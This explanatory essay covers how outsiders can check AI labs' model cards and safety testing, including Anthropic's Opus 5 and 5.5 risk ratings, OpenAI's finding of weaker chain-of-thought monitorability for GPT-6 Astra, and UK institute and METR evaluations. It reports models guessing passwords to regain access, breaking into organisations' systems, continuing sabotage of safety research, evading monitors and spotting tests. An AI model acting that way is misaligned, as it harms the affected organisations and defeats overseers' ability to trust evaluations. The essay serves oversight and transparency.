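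A lab can also publish parts of a card late. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, days after the model's release. When it released Opus 5, it was still setting up the bug bounty, in which outsiders try to trick the model into following hidden instructions. It promised to add the results later.

Another warning sign is a test that has disappeared since the last card. Anthropic dropped a hacking test called CyberGym from the Opus 5 card because the best models were getting nearly full marks. It explained why and added a test of a harder skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack, so this removal gives little cause for concern.

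The missing biology tests are more troubling. Anthropic said it left out tests with human participants, the most expensive kind, because Opus 5 didn't go beyond Mythos 5, an earlier model. But Opus 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 or slightly better on the automated biology tests. Anthropic judged it weaker overall partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs and delivered 17 in one and none in the other. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't run the experiment at scale, and three runs are weak grounds for leaving out the tests with human participants.

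Outsiders should also notice when a lab replaces a test with opinion. Anthropic used to test its models on a set of AI research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't speed up research much. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. In one task, making a piece of software run 300 times faster counted as 40 hours of human work, and Opus 5 made it run 449 times faster. Passing doesn't prove that a model can replace a researcher, so the tasks no longer show whether a model could speed up research much.

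Anthropic now judges whether Opus 5 could replace its staff mainly by their experience of using it, and they found it was not close. It also uses an index of overall capability and internal measures of its own pace, which it only partly publishes "for competitive reasons". In February it had surveyed employees about Opus 4.6, to which thezvi responded "Yikes" in *Claude Opus 4.6*. By July, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the company was still "going on vibes" and showed no sign of fixing the problem.

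People who work with a model every day probably know more about its limits than a test it has already passed can show. But outsiders can't reproduce their judgement, and many of these people own shares in the company that makes the model.

The fourth sign is less time for outside testers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests, including those by outsiders, from months to days. Such cuts are easier to see when labs publish how many hours testers spent. For Opus 5, one contractor spent roughly 100 hours trying to get past the hacking safeguards and completed one task, and another spent about 16 hours and completed none. If a later model's card reports 20 hours and 4 hours instead, readers can ask why the testing time fell.

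### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July 2026 and the Opus 5.5 card on 22 September. In both, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. The rating was worse in the second, but a reader with only the two cards would have trouble finding out why.

| Card | Rating of alignment risk | Explanation |
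|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | "Low" in the summary, corrected to "very low" on 25 June | The summary didn't match the section it summarised |
| Opus 5, July | Very low | Unchanged from earlier models |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | "Low rather than very low" | Greater uncertainty after recent incidents |
| Opus 5.5, September | "Remains" low | Refers to the August Risk Report |

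The June correction is recorded in the changelog Anthropic added to that card. The apparent fall in risk in July was only the correction of a mistake, but someone who compared only the original summaries would have thought the risk had fallen and then risen again in September.

In July, Anthropic had several kinds of evidence for its assessment of "very low". Opus 5 did better than its recent predecessors in an automated audit of about 3,200 simulated investigations. Monitoring of training found nothing more worrying than before. When staff used the model, it tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the exchanges that Anthropic monitored. In one case, an early snapshot of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic didn't regard these cases as a significant risk because the model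 was trying to finish the user's task.

Anthropic had also carried over the rating from its reports on Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so any mistake in rating those models would also affect Opus 5's rating. On 30 July, six days after publishing the card, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests going back to April. The break-ins had therefore already happened when it rated the risk "very low".

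Anthropic announced the change in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The full argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which breaks the risk into a series of claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and widespread misalignment that it has failed to notice. If they do, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

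Some invented numbers show how an incident can change a rating built this way. If the chance of hidden misalignment is 1% and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the risk is:

1% × 40% = 0.4%

If the lab concludes after a break-in that the first chance is 2%, its estimate of the risk doubles to 0.8%, even though the model's test scores haven't changed.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model the best performer to date on the behavioural audit. An outsider who followed only the audit would have thought the risk was falling. But Anthropic gave more weight to what its models had done to real organisations. This was sensible, because those incidents had exposed a weakness that its tests missed.

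The September card also includes results less flattering than those in the launch announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated when it acted as an agent without the usual extra safeguards. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

The audit changed between the two cards. Anthropic used about 1,600 scenarios in July, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports roughly 2,000 for September. The company also broadened its alignment tests to include impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. These changes are improvements, but because of them, readers should compare the old and new models within the September card rather than compare September's scores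 with July's.

Neither rating came with a number, so outsiders can't tell how much worse "low" is than "very low". At a nuclear plant, a finding that moves from green to white has crossed a published limit of one in a million. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing a worse rating and giving the reason. It could make the next change easier to follow by stating the previous rating in every card and giving a probability range for each rating.

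### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lab can have another model read this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI's customers normally see only a summary of it, so they can't judge for themselves how well such monitoring works.

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote in the model's card that Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought could be monitored. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that, according to the card, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

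OpenAI also gave reasons why the finding might be less serious than it sounds. It came largely from tests in which researchers had told Astra to evade the monitor. OpenAI had found no sign that the model hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Even so, the monitor had become less reliable when a model was trying to hide something, which is when a monitor is most valuable.

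In August, OpenAI announced that it was expanding chain-of-thought monitoring as part of its response to Astra's hacking ability. Weeks later, outsiders learned that this safeguard worked less well on Astra than on earlier models. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

SB 53 doesn't require a measure of monitorability, so OpenAI could probably have left it out. Journalists had already reported on Astra's unusual design, called a looped transformer, and their reports may have made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent. But only OpenAI could supply test results, and it published them even though they reflected badly on its newest product.

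Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other labs copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If labs measured monitorability the same way, outsiders could see whether the decline at OpenAI was spreading.

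### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For the index, Stanford researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its most important model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company gets one point for each item it discloses. Some companies submit the information themselves, and the researchers collect it for the others.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
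|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in between. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing they used for training, and about what happened once people were using their models.

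The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies that disclosed little. The index also gives every indicator the same weight, so a company could gain as much by publishing its energy use as by publishing a dangerous test result. IBM got the top score without training one of the most capable models. An outsider looking for warning signs should ignore the total and check whether a particular lab has stopped disclosing anything.

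### Testing a released model

Unlike BP's neighbours, people outside an AI lab can check some of the claims in a model card. Once the model is released, they can repeat a published test and report any difference in the result. Thousands of people can do this at once, and the lab doesn't choose them.

However, an ordinary account may not reach the model the tester wants to study. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Someone who tried to measure Opus 5.5's hacking skills through an ordinary account would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. Rerouting is a sensible safeguard, and Anthropic lets verified security professionals apply for wider access. But testers then need the company's approval to check one of its more important safety claims.

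### What Britain's institute and METR could test

Britain's AI Security Institute had much better access to Opus 5. Anthropic gave the institute early versions before release and printed its findings word for word in the card. For the alignment tests, the institute could read the model's full reasoning, and the safety filters outside the model were switched off.

| Test | Number of tries | Result for Opus 5 |
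|---|---|---|
| Attack a simulated company network | 10 | Succeeded in 8 |
| Attack a similar network with basic defences | Not given | Reached step 22 of 23 at best |
| Attack a simulated industrial control system | Not given | Reached 3 of 5 goals at best |
| Continue sabotaging safety research after an apparent start | 1,482 | Continued in 2 |

The institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders. Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so a later model that succeeded nine times out of ten wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous.

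In the sabotage test, the institute gave each model a record in which it seemed to have already begun undermining safety research, and checked whether it continued. Mythos 5 did so in 13.6% of samples, compared with 0.1% for Opus 5. Anthropic released the two models within weeks of each other, and the sample was large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A university could afford to repeat the network test, but access is a bigger obstacle. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. That would cost about $500 at Opus 5's ordinary price of $5 per million for text sent to it, and repeated text costs much less. But a normal account has filters that block attacks, and Anthropic now prevents newer accounts from editing the earlier context of a conversation with Opus 5.5. This restriction is meant to stop rivals from copying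 the model, but it may also stop outsiders from planting the false record that the sabotage test needs.

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to its successes:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

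Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 0.7, the model completes half of the 8-hour tasks, about 80% of the 2-hour tasks and about 20% of the 32-hour tasks. METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but few of them take a person longer than a working day. For a model that completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate of h depends on a handful of long ones.

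METR can run many of these tests on a released model without special permission, but it needs the lab's help to test a model before release or to read the model's full reasoning. METR tested both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 before release. In the summary of each model's card, Anthropic wrote only one sentence about outside testing of the model's AI research ability, saying that the findings were consistent with its own assessment. The British institute's results are far more informative because they came with sample sizes, comparisons and a list of weaknesses.

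### Unreleased models, recognised tests and new versions

Outsiders can't test a model without access to it. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company later released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It published a card documenting the model, but the general public couldn't check the card's claims. The August Risk Report has a section on unreleased models and refers to one model only as "Model 2". Outsiders can read Anthropic's view of such models but can't query the models themselves.

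Even with full access, testers may see only good behaviour if the model detects the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads and measured far more pollution than the laboratory tests had shown, and Volkswagen later admitted using the software. An AI model could behave the same way without being programmed to, because it may learn during training what a test looks like.

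When the British institute asked Opus 5 to tell its tests from records of real use, the model was right 95% of the time, up from 88% for Mythos 5. Without being asked, it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of cases in one evaluation and 2.8% in the other. These low figures aren't very reassuring, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this when it examined the internal activity of an early snapshot. In a task about checking expenses, the model seemed to be considering what a grader would want, although neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned a grader.

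The institute therefore said it couldn't be confident that good results in its tests would carry over to real use. It has worked with Anthropic to make tests more realistic, which reduces suspicious remarks. Outsiders can help by collecting examples from people's everyday use, much as the Volkswagen researchers tested the cars outside the laboratory.

Outsiders may still be testing a model when the lab releases its successor. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only 60 days after Opus 5, so a three-month study begun on the day Opus 5 came out would have been out of date before it ended. A lab can also change the filters around a model without changing its name, so two careful testers may get different answers a month apart. To find out whether the model has changed, testers need to record the date, exact version, settings and any account restrictions, and repeat the test on the next release.
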